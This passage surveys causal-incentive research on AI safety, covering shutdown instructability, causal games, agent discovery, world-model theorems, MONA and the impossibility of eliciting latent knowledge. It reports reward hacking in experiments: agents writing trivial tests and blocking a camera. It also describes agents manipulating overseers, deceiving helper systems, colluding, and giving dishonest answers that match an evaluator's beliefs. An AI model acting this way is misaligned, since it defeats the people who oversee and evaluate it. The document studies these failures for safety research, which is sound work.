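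CIRL can fail this test because it depends on the agent's assumptions about people. In one example, manipulation makes some operators misreport which of three options they want, while others always report correctly. A CIRL agent that expects the operator to misreport manipulates them and corrects for the expected error. If the operator is instead the type that reports correctly, their expected utility is −2/3. An agent that follows instructions without manipulating gives both types an expected utility of 2/3.

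The definition still allows some manipulation. An agent could cure cancer while manipulating people into giving it more computing power, as long as the overall result was good enough that a vigilant person would leave it on.

Carey and Everitt also propose an algorithm that maximises any chosen reward subject to the three conditions, and finds a policy that meets them if one exists. But vigilance and caution both refer to the person's true utility, and designers who could write that down could have the agent maximise it directly. In practice they would need substitutes. Penalties for large or irreversible effects might stand in for caution. Debate between AI advisers, or tools for inspecting a system's internal workings, might help people stay vigilant. It is unknown whether any of these comes close enough. Obedience doesn't depend on the person's values, but it does require a definition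 of shutdown, which is difficult for a system that runs an electricity network or has passed its work on to other agents.

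## The working group and its turn to a theory of agency

Path-specific objectives and shutdown instructability both start from a diagram in which the agent's decisions and utilities are already marked. From 2021, the researchers behind this work asked what justifies those marks and how to draw systems with several agents. By 2023, most of them worked at universities.

### From DeepMind papers to a working group

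Four DeepMind researchers wrote the 2019 comparison of safety frameworks. The progress report by Everitt and colleagues, published two years later, had six authors. Three of them, Ryan Carey, Lewis Hammond and James Fox, were at the University of Oxford. A fourth, Eric Langlois, was affiliated with DeepMind, the University of Toronto and the Vector Institute, according to the AAAI paper by Everitt and colleagues.

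The progress report announced a website for the papers and software. It also set out plans to extend the incentive concepts to several decisions and several agents, and to study influence that arises as a side effect. The researchers also wanted to respond to Armstrong and Gorman's objection and to give decision and utility nodes a clearer meaning.

The software was PyCID, a Python library. A user lists a diagram's arrows and gives each variable a probability distribution. The library can then compute optimal policies, find Nash equilibria and check which incentives the graph permits. For the heating controller described earlier, for example, it could calculate that seeing the temperature is worth 0.3. PyCID makes diagrams quicker to analyse, but it doesn't help users decide what to put in them.

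In August 2022, the DeepMind/ELLIS CSML Seminar Series introduced Tom Everitt as the leader of a small DeepMind team working on causal approaches to AGI safety. By then, the wider collaboration was becoming the Causal Incentives Working Group. The July 2023 tutorial by Carey and colleagues lists thirteen members of the group.

| Institution | Members in July 2023 |
|---|---|
| Google DeepMind | Tom Everitt, Jon Richens |
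| University of Oxford | Ryan Carey, James Fox, Lewis Hammond, David Hyland, Shreshth Malik |
| Imperial College London | Matt MacDermott, Francis Rhys Ward |
| New York University | Sebastian Benthall |
| King's College London | Milad Kazemi |
| University College London | Reuben Adams |
| University of Barcelona | Damiano Fornasiere |

Everitt is the only member on this list who wrote the 2019 comparison. The Causal Incentives Working Group's website lists that comparison as one of twenty papers.

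Doctoral research contributed to the program from the beginning. Everitt came to the subject through a doctorate at the Australian National University under Marcus Hutter, who later co-wrote the reward tampering paper. Carey's 2024 doctoral thesis developed impact incentives and the tests for agents that make more than one decision. Oxford researchers did most of the work on games. *Reasoning about Causality in Games* had six authors, five at Oxford and Everitt at DeepMind.

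### Causal games

Koller and Milch's diagrams could already represent several agents, but their arrows didn't have to be causal. Hammond and colleagues required causal arrows and called the result a causal game. Each agent has its own decision and utility nodes, and the arrows show what an outside intervention would change. A structural version, built like the structural causal influence models described earlier, lets researchers answer counterfactual questions too.

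In an example from the 2021 progress report, a store sets a price of either 10 or 5, and a customer decides whether to buy. The store knows how much stock it has, and the customer knows how much they want the product. The customer will always pay 5, and 60 percent of the time they want the product enough to pay 10. An overstocked store must pay 6 in extra rent if the customer doesn't buy. The store's expected profits are as follows.

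| | Charge 10 | Charge 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Normal stock | 6.0 | 5.0 |
| Overstocked | 3.6 | 5.0 |

The store therefore charges full price unless it is overstocked.

Now suppose somebody makes the customer buy at any price. If an overstocked store knows this, it raises its price to 10 and doubles its profit. If it doesn't know, it keeps charging 5 and earns the same as before. Hammond and colleagues call the first case a pre-policy intervention, because the store chooses its policy afterwards, and the second a post-policy intervention.

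To represent this difference, they give every variable an extra node for its mechanism, the rule by which the variable depends on its parents. The mechanism of a decision is the agent's policy. In the store game, an arrow from the customer's policy to the store's policy means that the store would set its prices differently if it knew the customer's policy had changed.

A game can have several equilibria, so a causal question about it can have several answers. Hammond and colleagues therefore ask about all the equilibria, for instance whether an intervention would raise an agent's payoff in every one. They can also exclude some equilibria as unrealistic. In the store game, the customer might threaten never to pay 10, and the store might give in and always charge 5. This is an equilibrium because neither could gain by deviating alone, but it is unrealistic because the threat is empty: a customer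 who really wanted the product would pay 10 if they had to.

Game theorists rule out empty threats by requiring rational play in every subgame, a part of the game that can be solved separately. In the causal diagram, the customer's choice at a given price is a subgame because the store's stock doesn't affect the customer's utility. The usual game tree has no such subgame, because the customer doesn't know the store's stock and so can't tell which branch they are on. Requiring rational play in every subgame therefore rules out the threat in the causal diagram but not in the tree.

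Causal games let the program diagram systems such as debate, but they did not provide a general theory of what several agents together have an incentive to influence. To predict how policies will adapt, a modeller also has to assume how the agents choose their policies.

### A test for agents

Someone still has to decide which variables are decisions and which are utilities. The 2019 comparison had relied on the intentional stance for this. In *Discovering Agents*, Kenton, Kumar and colleagues (2022) proposed an experimental test instead. They define an agent as a system that would choose a different policy if its actions had different effects. A firm is an agent by this definition because it would set different prices if its customers became more sensitive to price. A rock blocking a water pipe is not an agent, because it would not change if the pipe became wider.

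The same researchers use the example of a mouse to explain the test in *Discovering when an agent is present in a system* (2022), a summary for DeepMind's website. The mouse stands in the middle of three squares and chooses to go left or right. The floor is icy, so the mouse ends up on the side it chose with probability p = 0.75 and slips to the other side otherwise. The cheese is on the right with probability q = 0.9 and on the left otherwise. The mouse's utility is 1 if it gets the cheese and 0 if it doesn't.

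The variables are the mouse's choice D, its position X and its utility U, with arrows D → X → U. Their mechanisms are, respectively, the mouse's policy, the iciness of the floor (p) and the distribution of the cheese (q). The chances of getting the cheese follow from p and q. An experimenter changes one mechanism while keeping the others fixed, gives the mouse many trials to learn about the change, and then observes its policy.

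| Set-up | If the mouse chooses right | If it chooses left | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| p = 0.75, q = 0.9 | 0.70 | 0.30 | Right |
| Cheese moved: q = 0.1 | 0.30 | 0.70 | Left |
| Ice changed: p = 0.25 | 0.30 | 0.70 | Left |

The mouse adapts to both changes, so arrows run from both mechanisms to its policy. These arrows do not show whether the mouse wants the cheese or wants to be on a particular side. To find out, the experimenter makes the cheese independent of the mouse's position, for instance by handing it out at random, and then changes the ice again. The mouse no longer adapts, so it wanted to be on a particular side only as a way to get cheese.

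The utility U has no effects of its own, so there is nothing to disconnect when testing whether the mouse values the cheese for its own sake. The experimenter only has to check that the mouse adapts because of what its choice does. If the choice no longer affects where the mouse ends up, the mouse stops responding to where the cheese is. Kenton and colleagues call an arrow terminal if it passes both checks. Such an arrow leads from a utility's mechanism to a decision's mechanism. The only terminal arrow here runs from the distribution of the cheese to the mouse's policy, so the procedure marks U as a utility, D as a decision and X as a chance variable, and thus recovers the CID from experiments alone.

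Kenton and colleagues prove that the procedure always finds the right diagram under five assumptions. Agents must respond optimally to every change in the mechanisms and break ties consistently. Each connected group of decisions and utilities must belong to a single agent. Only decisions may have mechanisms with incoming terminal arrows. The experimenter must be able to make each variable depend on its parents in any deterministic way. Few real systems allow such experiments. For a large neural network, a single change to a mechanism could require a new training run.

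Whether something counts as an agent also depends on what the experimenter includes in the system. If somebody changes a heater so that it cools the room, the thermostat keeps working as before, so it isn't an agent. But its designers would have built it differently if they had known about the change, so the thermostat and its design process together are an agent. Similarly, Kenton and colleagues count the training process of a typical reinforcement learning system as an agent, but not the frozen policy it produces. The frozen policies in the 2019 comparison were therefore not agents by this definition. The definition attributes the training reward to the training process, and doesn't settle what a trained policy will pursue in a new situation.

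The test's result also depends on which variables the modeller includes. If the mouse's diagram leaves out the cheese, the test marks the mouse's position as its utility.

### Earlier diagrams reconsidered

Kenton and colleagues used their test to check some of the program's own diagrams, including the one for the redesigned recommender, whose reward was the number of predicted clicks. They pointed out that whether the recommender still has an incentive to change users' opinions depends on how engineers obtain the predictions.

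If engineers train the predictor on ordinary records of past clicks, a change in how posts affect people's opinions would change the records, and therefore the predictions and the recommender's policy. In the earlier example, this predictor would predict a click rate of 65 percent for polarising posts and 50 percent for neutral ones, so the recommender would again choose to polarise its users. If the engineers instead remove the effect of changed opinions from the predictions, as the original designers probably intended, this problem disappears, but the CID stays the same.

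Kenton and colleagues wrote that the example casts doubt on graphical incentive analysis in general. They propose trusting such an analysis only if the mechanisms of all non-decision variables are unaffected by other mechanisms. This condition is stricter than requiring correct arrows between the ordinary variables, and someone looking at a CID can't check it.

The test also helped address a criticism from Paul Christiano, who had questioned the reliability of incentive analysis for actor-critic learning in 2019. Someone could reasonably draw the critic as the only agent, and the diagram would then show no instrumental control incentive on the state of the world, although the system as a whole tries to influence it. The test finds two agents, the actor and the critic, so the single-agent analysis doesn't apply. A simpler diagram that treats the whole system as one agent does show the incentive.

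However, the test wrongly assigns all the human's and robot's decisions in CIRL to a single agent. The two share a utility, which breaks the assumption that each connected group belongs to one agent. This is a significant failure for a method meant to support safety analysis, because CIRL is designed around the difference between a human who knows the goal and a robot that doesn't. Kenton and colleagues hoped to fix the problem in later work.

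### The 2023 posts

The Causal Incentives Working Group's *Towards Causal Foundations of Safe AGI* is a sequence of five blog posts from 2023, written for researchers from a range of backgrounds. In the first, Everitt, Hammond and colleagues say they hope to build "a theory of agency". They want to know what kinds of agents are possible, when a language model becomes one, and when a group of agents becomes an agent itself. They also ask how to recognise and measure agency, how people lose it, and what moral demands different kinds of agents make. They argue that causality is relevant because an agent's goals cause its behaviour, and because concepts such as harm, manipulation and fairness concern what influences what.

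The second post, *Causality: A Brief Introduction*, by Hammond, Everitt and colleagues, covers the different kinds of causal model. In its main example, Mr Jones runs his sprinkler only when it isn't raining, and the grass turns green only if it rains or the sprinkler is on. Suppose the sprinkler is on and the grass is green. The running sprinkler shows that it isn't raining, so the grass would not have been green with the sprinkler off. The post combines Pearl's three levels of model with the number of agents (none, one or several) to give nine kinds of model.

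One reader objected that someone has to divide the world into variables before drawing a causal graph, and that an AI might divide it differently. The reader imagined a sprinkler that should run when a violet cube is on the lawn. If the cube is painted with a fine mixture of red and blue, a person sees violet but the sensor doesn't, so the sprinkler stays off and the grass dies. One of the researchers agreed that causality depends on the chosen variables, but replied that natural language has the same problem. The researcher added that the group mostly used causality as a language for describing AI systems precisely.

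The third post, *Agency from a causal perspective*, by MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, treats agency as a matter of degree. An agent has options to choose from, its choices affect the world, and it adapts its behaviour to its goals. MacDermott and colleagues divide adaptation into speed, effectiveness, robustness to changes in the environment and the ability to take on new goals. They add coherence (how consistently an agent's decisions serve the same goal) and self-preservation. A system can score high on one dimension and low on another. AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go program, pursues its goal more coherently than a person does but has far fewer options. A satnav is somewhat goal-directed but has no drive to preserve itself, so MacDermott and colleagues suggest that designers might be able to build useful systems that are only partly agents.

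In the fourth post, *Incentives from a causal perspective*, Everitt, Fox and colleagues restate the four incentive concepts and acknowledge some of their limits. A graph can show whether an agent may respond to a command, but not whether it will respond appropriately. When there are several agents, extra information can make an agent worse off, for example because an adversary who knows that the agent has learned something may behave more cautiously.

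The fifth post, *Reward Hacking from a Causal Perspective*, by Ward, Everitt and colleagues, is the closest to the 2019 comparison. It starts with a system trained on human feedback. The system's behaviour can influence people's preferences, which affect the feedback they give, so the graph permits an instrumental control incentive on those preferences. Ward and colleagues then add remedies to the graph and examine what remains of the incentive.

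| Remedy | What it adds or changes | What remains |
|---|---|---|
| Scalable oversight, which includes debate and IDA | A helper system advises the person on what feedback to give | The system can gain by manipulating the person and by deceiving the helper |
| Interpretability | The person sees an interpretation of the system's internal workings | The system can gain by making its internal workings misleading |
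| Impact measures | A penalty for moving preferences away from a baseline | The system can gain by keeping people from developing new interests |
| Path-specific objectives | The objective ignores effects that run through preferences | Preferences can still shift as a side effect, as in an echo chamber |

For interpretability, the mechanism test helps decide where to put the decision node. Different feedback in training would have produced a different network, but the network's internal activity would still lead to behaviour in the same way. The internal activity is therefore the decision, and the system can gain from how that activity affects the person's interpretation. Ward and colleagues also consider whether a helper might collude with the system it is supposed to criticise, which could happen if the helper reasons about its policy as a whole and expects the other system to cooperate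 in return. A diagram in which each agent chooses its best action given the other's policy would not capture this possibility.

The sequence was supposed to cover agency, incentives, misspecification, generalisation, fairness and corrigibility. Agency and incentives each have a post, and the post on reward hacking deals with misspecification. Generalisation, fairness and corrigibility have none, although the group's 2023 tutorial included sessions on all three. Ward and colleagues promised a post on misgeneralisation. When a reader asked where it was, one of the researchers replied that it had been delayed and that most of its content would come from a paper, *Robust agents learn causal world models*.

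The program's questions had changed a good deal since 2019. The framework comparison took the existence of an agent as given and compared the assumptions behind different proposals. A complete theory of agency would help with such comparisons, since researchers could use it to check whether the agent in a diagram is really there. But most of the questions in the first post concern agents of every kind, including animals and organisations, and answering them would not by itself show whether debate is safer than reward modeling. The tutorial's map of the program reflects this change. It groups the 2019 comparison with causal games and the test for agents, as methods for turning a real system into a causal model, and has separate parts for working out incentives, defining ethical concepts and improving objectives.

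### World models in capable agents

The missing post was to cover a theorem that Richens and Everitt (2024) proved in *Robust agents learn causal world models*. The theorem states that an agent must have learned a causal model of its environment if it copes well with enough changes to that environment. It concerns the agent's policy and makes no assumption about how the agent was built or trained.

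An example shows how a policy can contain such a model. An agent guesses whether machines are faulty and earns 1 for each correct guess. One machine in five is faulty, and the agent knows this but the researcher studying it doesn't. The researcher tells the agent that somebody has broken a randomly chosen fraction r of the machines. The share of faulty machines is now

r + (1 − r) × 0.2.

The agent should guess "faulty" once this share is above one half, which happens when r passes 0.375. The researcher varies r, sees where the guess changes, and calculates the original rate of 20 percent from that point. In their proof, Richens and Everitt use many interventions of this kind, on all the variables that affect the agent's utility, to recover the probabilities and the arrows between the variables. This method can recover arrows between variables that the agent never observes.

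An approximate model can also be recovered from an imperfect agent. The agent's regret is the expected utility it loses compared with the best policy. If the agent in the example may lose up to 0.1 per guess, it could change its answer anywhere between r = 0.31 and r = 0.44, and the researcher's estimate of the original rate would be between 11 and 27 percent. Richens and Everitt show that for small amounts of regret, the error in the recovered model grows in proportion to the regret. The recovered graph may omit weak causal links. Conversely, an accurate causal model is enough to find a good policy after any such change.

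The theorem makes demanding assumptions. The agent must do well under every mixture of local interventions, each of which changes a variable in a way that doesn't depend on the others. These interventions must cover every variable in the environment. The agent is told which change has occurred but gets no further training. The researcher must know the agent's utility. The theorem also excludes a few finely tuned environments in which a variable affects the utility without ever affecting its average.

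The most important restriction for incentive analysis is that the agent's decision cannot affect the utility through the environment. This fits a classifier that labels images, but it excludes the recommender, whose posts affect clicks by changing opinions. It also excludes every instrumental control incentive on anything other than the utility itself. Richens and Everitt said the restriction mainly simplified the proofs, and they expected to be able to drop it.

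They also suggested that the theorem answers the objection that causal safety methods are impractical because causal models are so hard to learn. If a sufficiently capable agent has already learned the model, people could extract it from the agent. They tried this in 1,000 randomly generated environments, each with a binary decision and two hidden binary variables. They recovered approximate models from the agents' policies and studied how the models' error depended on the agents' regret.

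This is not yet enough to draw a diagram of a real system. Someone first has to choose the variables, then find out how the agent would act after interventions on all of them. They also need to know what the agent is trying to achieve, which is often what a safety researcher wants to find out. Anyone who assumed that the agent in the maze example was trying to reach doors would misinterpret its choices, because it had learned to seek red things instead.

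The theorem is more immediately useful for explaining why some agents fail. Carey and colleagues' tutorial applies it to a game-playing agent that learned the wrong goal because a coin was always in the same position during training. The coin determined the reward, but with its position fixed, the training data contained no correlation that could reveal this. The agent therefore could not learn the right causal graph, so by the theorem it could not generalise reliably to levels where the coin was somewhere else.

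*General agents contain world models* (2025) covers agents whose actions change their environment. The environment must have a finite number of states, and the agent must be able to observe each state and reach it from any other. The agent follows a deterministic policy for each goal it receives, and it must do nearly as well as possible on a large set of multi-step goals. Under these conditions, a researcher can use the policy alone to recover the probability that a given action in a given state leads to each next state.

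The method again looks for the point where the agent switches from one goal to the other. To estimate how often an action succeeds, the researcher has the agent take it n times and choose whether to aim for at most k successes or for more than k. A good agent picks the easier goal, so the value of k at which it switches is close to the expected number of successes. An imperfect agent may choose wrongly when the two goals are about equally hard, which happens when k is within roughly √n of the expected number. Dividing by n gives an error of order 1/√n in the estimated probability, so making the goals four times as long halves the error.

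*General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) extends the result to agents that see only part of their environment or act randomly. It also shows that a model can be recovered from less general agents than the original theorem required.

These results remove the restriction that mattered most for incentive analysis, but the model they provide predicts the next state from the current state and action, whereas a CID needs the state divided into meaningful variables. The same issue arose in the 2019 comparison, where a diagram with a single node for the state of the world didn't show that wireheading was possible. Someone who already knows which variables matter could use the recovered probabilities to work out the arrows between them, but the theorem doesn't identify those variables. It also assumes that the agent pursues the goals it is given.

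### Measuring goal-directedness

In 2023, MacDermott and colleagues asked whether researchers could measure goal-directedness in language models. They suggested that an agent's influence, adaptation and coherence might limit how goal-directed it can be, and that measuring goal-directedness could help evaluate dangerous capabilities.

In 2025, Everitt and several co-authors tested language models for goal-directedness, which they defined as the extent to which a model uses its abilities to pursue a goal it has been given. A model that fails at a task may lack the skill, or it may have the skill and not apply it fully. To tell which, the researchers used each model's results on parts of a task to estimate how well it could do on the whole task, then compared this estimate with its actual performance. The tasks required gathering information, sustained thinking and carrying out plans. Most of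 the models did worse than their abilities allowed, and prompts meant to motivate them had only a moderate effect.

This approach doesn't require drawing the model's environment as a CID or retraining the model under changed mechanisms, so it is much easier to apply than the 2022 test. It is also narrower, because the researchers choose the goal and measure how fully the model pursues it, while the 2022 test is meant to discover the goal.

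In *Causal Foundations of Collective Agency*, Jørgensen, Weichwald and Hammond (2026) examine when several agents amount to one. They are concerned that simple AI systems might inadvertently form a collective agent with goals and capabilities that none of them has alone. As in the 2019 comparison, they judge agency by behaviour, asking whether it makes sense to view a group's joint actions as rational and goal-directed.

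## Proposals designed or judged with incentive analysis

Everitt and his co-authors developed incentive analysis partly to help people judge safety proposals better. Other researchers may use the diagrams and terms only as a shared vocabulary, to describe a system they would have built anyway. They may also give an incentive analysis as a reason for a design, or change their judgment because of one and so adopt, reject or repair a proposal. A changed judgment is the strongest evidence of influence, but it is hard to establish because papers rarely record what their authors would have concluded without a diagram.

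### Short-sighted optimization with far-sighted approval

*MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025), which presents a training method from Google DeepMind, is the most developed case of using incentive analysis to justify a design. The method addresses reward hacking, in which an agent earns high reward in a way its designers would not want if they understood it. *MONA* defines a hack as multi-step if it needs at least two steps that earn the reward together but not separately, such as covering a sensor and then exploiting the covered sensor.

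Developers usually deal with reward hacking by noticing it and changing the reward, which works only if someone can tell that the behaviour is bad. AlphaGo's 37th move in its second game against Lee Sedol baffled top players but turned out to be brilliant. The reward in Go is exactly right, so a surprising move that wins is a good move. When the reward may be faulty, an overseer who sees a similarly baffling plan cannot tell whether it is brilliant or exploits a flaw in the reward.

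MONA stands for Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval. In ordinary reinforcement learning, the agent in state s_i chooses the action a_i that maximises

r(s_i, a_i) + E[Σ_{j>i} γ^{j−i} r(s_j, a_j)],

where the sum covers later rewards and γ discounts them. MONA drops the sum and maximises

r^I(s_i, a_i) + r^A(s_i, a_i).

Here r^I is the immediate reward and r^A is the overseer's approval, an estimate of how much the action will help with the rest of the task. The agent can still learn long plans, but only ones whose steps look useful to the overseer.

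Suppose an honest first step earns approval of 0.5 and leads to a later reward of 1, while covering a sensor earns no approval and leads to a later reward of 2. An ordinary agent that receives the same approval as part of its reward prefers to cover the sensor, since 2 is more than 1.5. A MONA agent compares only the approval for each step, 0.5 against 0, and takes the honest one. The overseer only needs to see no point in covering the sensor, and doesn't have to know that it is a trick.

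Farquhar and colleagues draw a causal influence diagram for each method. In both, the action affects the next state, and each state affects a reward and the state after it. In the ordinary diagram, every reward from step i onwards is a utility node. In the MONA diagram for a_i, only r_i^I and r_i^A are utility nodes. The later rewards still exist, but a_i isn't chosen to maximise them.

Their Theorem 3.1 compares the two diagrams, in which s_i now means the first state that the action influences. When a MONA agent chooses a_i, it has an instrumental control incentive on s_i, r_i^I and r_i^A, but not on any later state or reward. An ordinary agent has the incentive on all of them. The proof uses the path criterion, which looks for a directed path from the decision through a variable to a utility node. For ordinary reinforcement learning there is such a path to every later reward r_j:

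a_i → s_i → s_{i+1} → … → s_j → r_j.

For MONA, the only paths to a utility node are a_i → s_i → r_i^I and a_i → s_i → r_i^A. Later rewards are not utility nodes and do not lead to any, so no path to a utility node passes through a later state.

The proof supports the claim about MONA better than the claim about ordinary agents. A path makes an incentive possible but doesn't guarantee it, so an ordinary agent may lack some of the incentives that the theorem attributes to it. The safety argument relies only on the absence of certain paths for a MONA agent.

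MONA also requires designers to keep the arrow from s_{i+1} to r_i^A out of the diagram. That arrow appears if the overseer waits to see what an action leads to before approving it, and it again gives the agent a path to a utility node through a later state. Farquhar and colleagues therefore rank ways of producing approval by how much they depend on outcomes. The safest is for overseers to ask whether the action would help them finish the task themselves. A less restrictive option is to predict how useful the action will be if the agent carries on. At the other extreme, the overseer lets the whole task run in the real world and calculates approval from the final reward, which turns MONA back into ordinary reinforcement learning.

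### The test-writing and camera experiments

In the main experiment, a language model, Gemini 1.5 Flash, solved programming problems in two steps. It first wrote ten test cases, and a second, fixed model scored them for validity and correctness but not for how much of the problem they covered. It then wrote the program, and its reward was the fraction of its own tests that the program passed, minus a small penalty for long code. The researchers used 649 problems for training and 500 for evaluation, and trained each method with ten random seeds. Because Gemini was already good at such problems, they prompted it to act as a bad programmer to leave room for improvement.

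Both methods used the same rewards, but ordinary training also credited the test-writing step with the reward that the program earned later. After about 500 training steps, the ordinary agent typically wrote one trivial test ten times. Asked to sort a list, it tested only the list 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, which is already in order, and wrote a program that returned its input unchanged. The tests were correct, so they scored well, and the program passed them all. Later in training, the agent repeated one test and wrote a program that returned a constant. The MONA agent wrote more varied tests and a program that sorted the list. It earned less measured reward but did better on high-quality tests that the researchers had held back.

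The camera experiment used a four-by-four grid with two boxes and a hole in one corner. The designers wanted the agent to push one box into the hole. A camera pointed at the hole ended the episode when it detected a box going in, but the agent could block the camera with one box and then push both in. The agent received a reward of 1 for each box in the hole and lost 0.01 for each step, up to a limit of 50 steps. Pushing in both boxes therefore earned at least 1.5, while pushing in one earned at most 1, so the agent always got more reward by hacking.

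Farquhar and colleagues varied how many steps ahead the agent optimised, from 1 (MONA) to 50 (ordinary reinforcement learning). With accurate approval, the one-step agent pushed in one box, and agents with longer horizons learned to block the camera. When the researchers added noise to the approval, agents needed a longer horizon to do the task at all. Even with a lot of noise, agents with some horizons performed well without hacking.

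The approval in this experiment came from a policy that already solved the task as intended. The result therefore shows that short-sighted training can use good approval, but it does not show that people could give equally good approval for a task they do not know how to do.

The researchers used the same grid to test whether MONA works only because approval steers the agent away from ever trying the hack. They started from a neural network that always blocked the camera and trained it with MONA. It unlearned the hack in about as many steps as a new network took to learn the intended behaviour. This supports the explanation in the theorem, since an agent that has already found the hack gives it up only if training stops rewarding it.

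In a third setting, about loan applications, a model given ordinary training learned to pass on information it was supposed to leave out. MONA prevented this, but the problem returned when approval was based on simulated outcomes.

A fourth experiment was inconclusive. Two agents bid against each other in a series of auctions, and each could afford to pay more than the other in exactly half of them. The researchers expected ordinary training to teach the agents to take turns winning at very low prices. The agents tried several ways of coordinating, including hiding information about their limits in the size of their first bids, but they ended up bidding as high as they could afford, just as they did under MONA. The researchers blamed the complicated training set-up. The result also illustrates that an agent may fail to learn a strategy that would earn it more reward.

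### What the theorem leaves open

The theorem doesn't cover hacks that take a single step. In the test-writing task, the model could use the second step alone to write a program that recognises each test input and returns the expected output, and MONA would not discourage this. MONA also would not discourage a chatbot from telling users what they want to hear. Developers have to choose steps small enough to evaluate, and Farquhar and colleagues argue that a hack within one step is often easier to detect than a longer one.

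The agent also keeps an incentive to influence the approver, which follows from the theorem because approval is a utility node that the action can affect. The agent could gain by giving a persuasive but false account of why its action will help. Letting it explain itself may help the overseer judge unfamiliar plans, but it also makes this kind of hack more likely.

The theorem is about the objective used in training, so it doesn't cover goals that a model acquires in some other way. For example, a model that developers have given a certain character may pursue hacks that suit that character, even though this stage of training doesn't reward them. Readers had raised the same problem with learned goals in response to the 2019 diagrams.

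Finally, an agent can set up a hack by accident. The first step may happen to look good in the short term, and the agent may then exploit the result. Looking further ahead also does not always bring more reward. Farquhar and colleagues construct a small decision problem in which an agent that looks one step ahead gets a total reward of 91 and an agent that looks two steps ahead gets −91. They therefore could not prove that short-sighted training rules out a given class of hacks, although they think long hacks are very unlikely to arise by luck.

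They did prove that MONA finds an optimal policy if approval equals the value that an optimal policy would go on to obtain, and that it does at least as well as an expert if approval equals the value that the expert would go on to obtain. But MONA would probably never find AlphaGo's 37th move, because no overseer would have approved it. In 2025, the researchers advised developers not to use MONA on the systems of the time, because they thought better monitoring was enough for those systems.

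### Whether the diagram came first

The diagram seems to have been used to explain MONA rather than to design it. According to the paper's contribution statement, Rohin Shah and Sebastian Farquhar developed the initial goals and plan, and David Lindner led the formal work. Tom Everitt is thanked in the acknowledgements for conversations about "applying the causal incentive diagram framework to our work", which implies that the work had already begun. In 2014, before the program began, Paul Christiano had proposed training agents on approval.

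But Farquhar knew the framework well, as he was first author of the 2022 paper on path-specific objectives. Farquhar and colleagues also note that the program's redesigned recommender, which earned reward for predicted clicks, is a special case of MONA with no reward from the environment. Earlier work on which effects an objective should ignore may have influenced MONA before anyone drew a diagram of it.

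The theorem probably didn't change anyone's judgment of MONA. Anyone who reads the objective can see that it leaves out later rewards, and the MONA paper calls the proof straightforward. The diagram is more useful for the rule about approval, because it shows which arrow would restore the incentive.

### Honest answers that nobody can check

MONA needs an overseer who can judge each step, but for some questions the overseer cannot check the answer at all. In 2021, Paul Christiano, Ajeya Cotra and Mark Xu described the problem of eliciting latent knowledge (ELK), which is to train a capable AI system to report its beliefs honestly, even about things its developers cannot observe. Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026), in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, restate the problem using CIDs. Everitt and Jonathan Richens, who proved the theorem about world models in robust agents, are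 among the paper's five authors.

Their example is an AI weather reporter that receives measurements of temperature, rainfall and wind speed, along with a question, and gives an answer. One question is whether the sun was shining. Sunshine affects the measurements, so the diagram has an arrow from sunshine to each of them. Information links run from the measurements to the answer. But the developers have no record of sunshine, so they cannot reward the system for being right about it, and the diagram has no arrow from sunshine to the utility node.

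Honesty depends on what the system believes, so Friedl and colleagues use two models, one of the real environment (M*) and one of the agent's beliefs about it (M^A). An answer is truthful if it matches the real value of the variable Y. An answer y is honest if the agent considers no other value ŷ more likely:

P_{M^A}(Y = y | observations) ≥ P_{M^A}(Y = ŷ | observations) for every ŷ.

Suppose the report describes a cold, wet day and the system puts the chance that the sun did not shine at 80 percent. The honest answer is then "no sun", and "sun" would be dishonest even if the sun did shine. The definition depends only on the system's best guess, not its confidence, so a system that is 51 percent sure should give the same answer as one that is 99 percent sure.

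Friedl and colleagues prove that if an agent's observations settle the answer and the agent is capable enough, its honest answers are the true ones. Rewarding true answers would then reward honesty, but an evaluator has to decide which answers to reward and may be wrong. Suppose the developers assume that every dry day is sunny. A system that can tell when a dry day was probably overcast still gets more reward for saying "sun". A first theorem generalises this example. If the evaluator makes mistakes in training that the agent can learn to predict, every agent that maximises the training reward under all conditions will be dishonest. It will give the answer that the evaluator believes, which makes it what the paper calls an evaluation simulator.

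The main theorem concerns an evaluator who makes no mistakes in training. It has four premises.

- The training objective rewards answers that match the evaluator's best guess.
- The evaluator's best guess is always correct under the conditions used in training.
- Under at least one set of conditions outside training, the evaluator gets something wrong.
- The training strategy is indifferent between all agents that act optimally in training. As far as the developers know, it could produce any of them.

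Under these premises, the strategy may produce an evaluation simulator instead of an honest agent. The proof compares the goal of giving the right answer with the goal of agreeing with the evaluator. In training, the two goals have the same optimal policies, so an agent with either goal gets the highest score. The goals differ only when the evaluator is wrong.

Suppose an engineer correctly labels 1,000 programs as working or faulty. An honest agent and a simulator, which predicts the engineer's labels, both score 1,000 out of 1,000. They then receive a program with a flaw too subtle for the engineer to find. The honest agent calls it faulty, but the simulator says it works, as the engineer would.

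The argument rests mostly on the fourth premise, that a strategy could produce any agent that does well in training. Given that premise, it only remains to show that the simulator does well in training. The "impossibility" in the title means that we can't be certain the strategy won't produce the simulator. The theorem doesn't give the probability that it will.

The result applies to strategies that select agents only by how they behave in training. More correct labels don't help unless they include the cases that the evaluator would get wrong. Training the agent until it is more capable doesn't help either, because an honest agent and a simulator can both reach any level of capability. The theorem doesn't apply if the developers have another reason to expect the honest agent, such as tools that read a model's beliefs from its internal activity, or knowledge that their training method favours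 honest agents over simulators. Friedl and colleagues suggest research on feedback from such tools but offer no solution. They also assume that the developers and the AI divide the world into the same variables, which may not be true of a very advanced system.

The theorem gives a precise reason for a failure that Christiano, Cotra and Xu had already described in 2021. They called the dishonest agent a human simulator. The paper uses the diagrams for its definitions, but its proof doesn't use any of the graphical criteria for incentives. It does, however, distinguish the utility used in training from the goal that the trained agent pursues, which the 2019 comparison did not.

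### Diagrams in a language model's prompt

Researchers outside the program have used CIDs in several ways. In *Enhancing LLM Agent Safety via Causal Influence Prompting* (Hahm, Jin and colleagues, 2025), a language model uses the program's PyCID software to build a CID before starting a task. The diagram shows the model's possible actions, the circumstances, and the outcomes to seek or avoid. Code then converts the diagram to text and adds it to the model's prompt. After each step, the model can update the diagram with what it has learned.

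The researchers, at the Korean institute KAIST, tested the method on tasks that involve controlling a phone, running code and using online tools. The table gives the percentage of risky or harmful tasks that an agent based on GPT-4o refused.

| Benchmark | Existing safety prompt | Diagram never updated | Diagram updated |
|---|---|---|---|
| MobileSafetyBench (phone control) | 26 | 37 | 80 |
| RedCode-Exec (running code) | 31 | 46 | 47 |
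| AgentHarm (online tools) | 74 | 85 | 87 |

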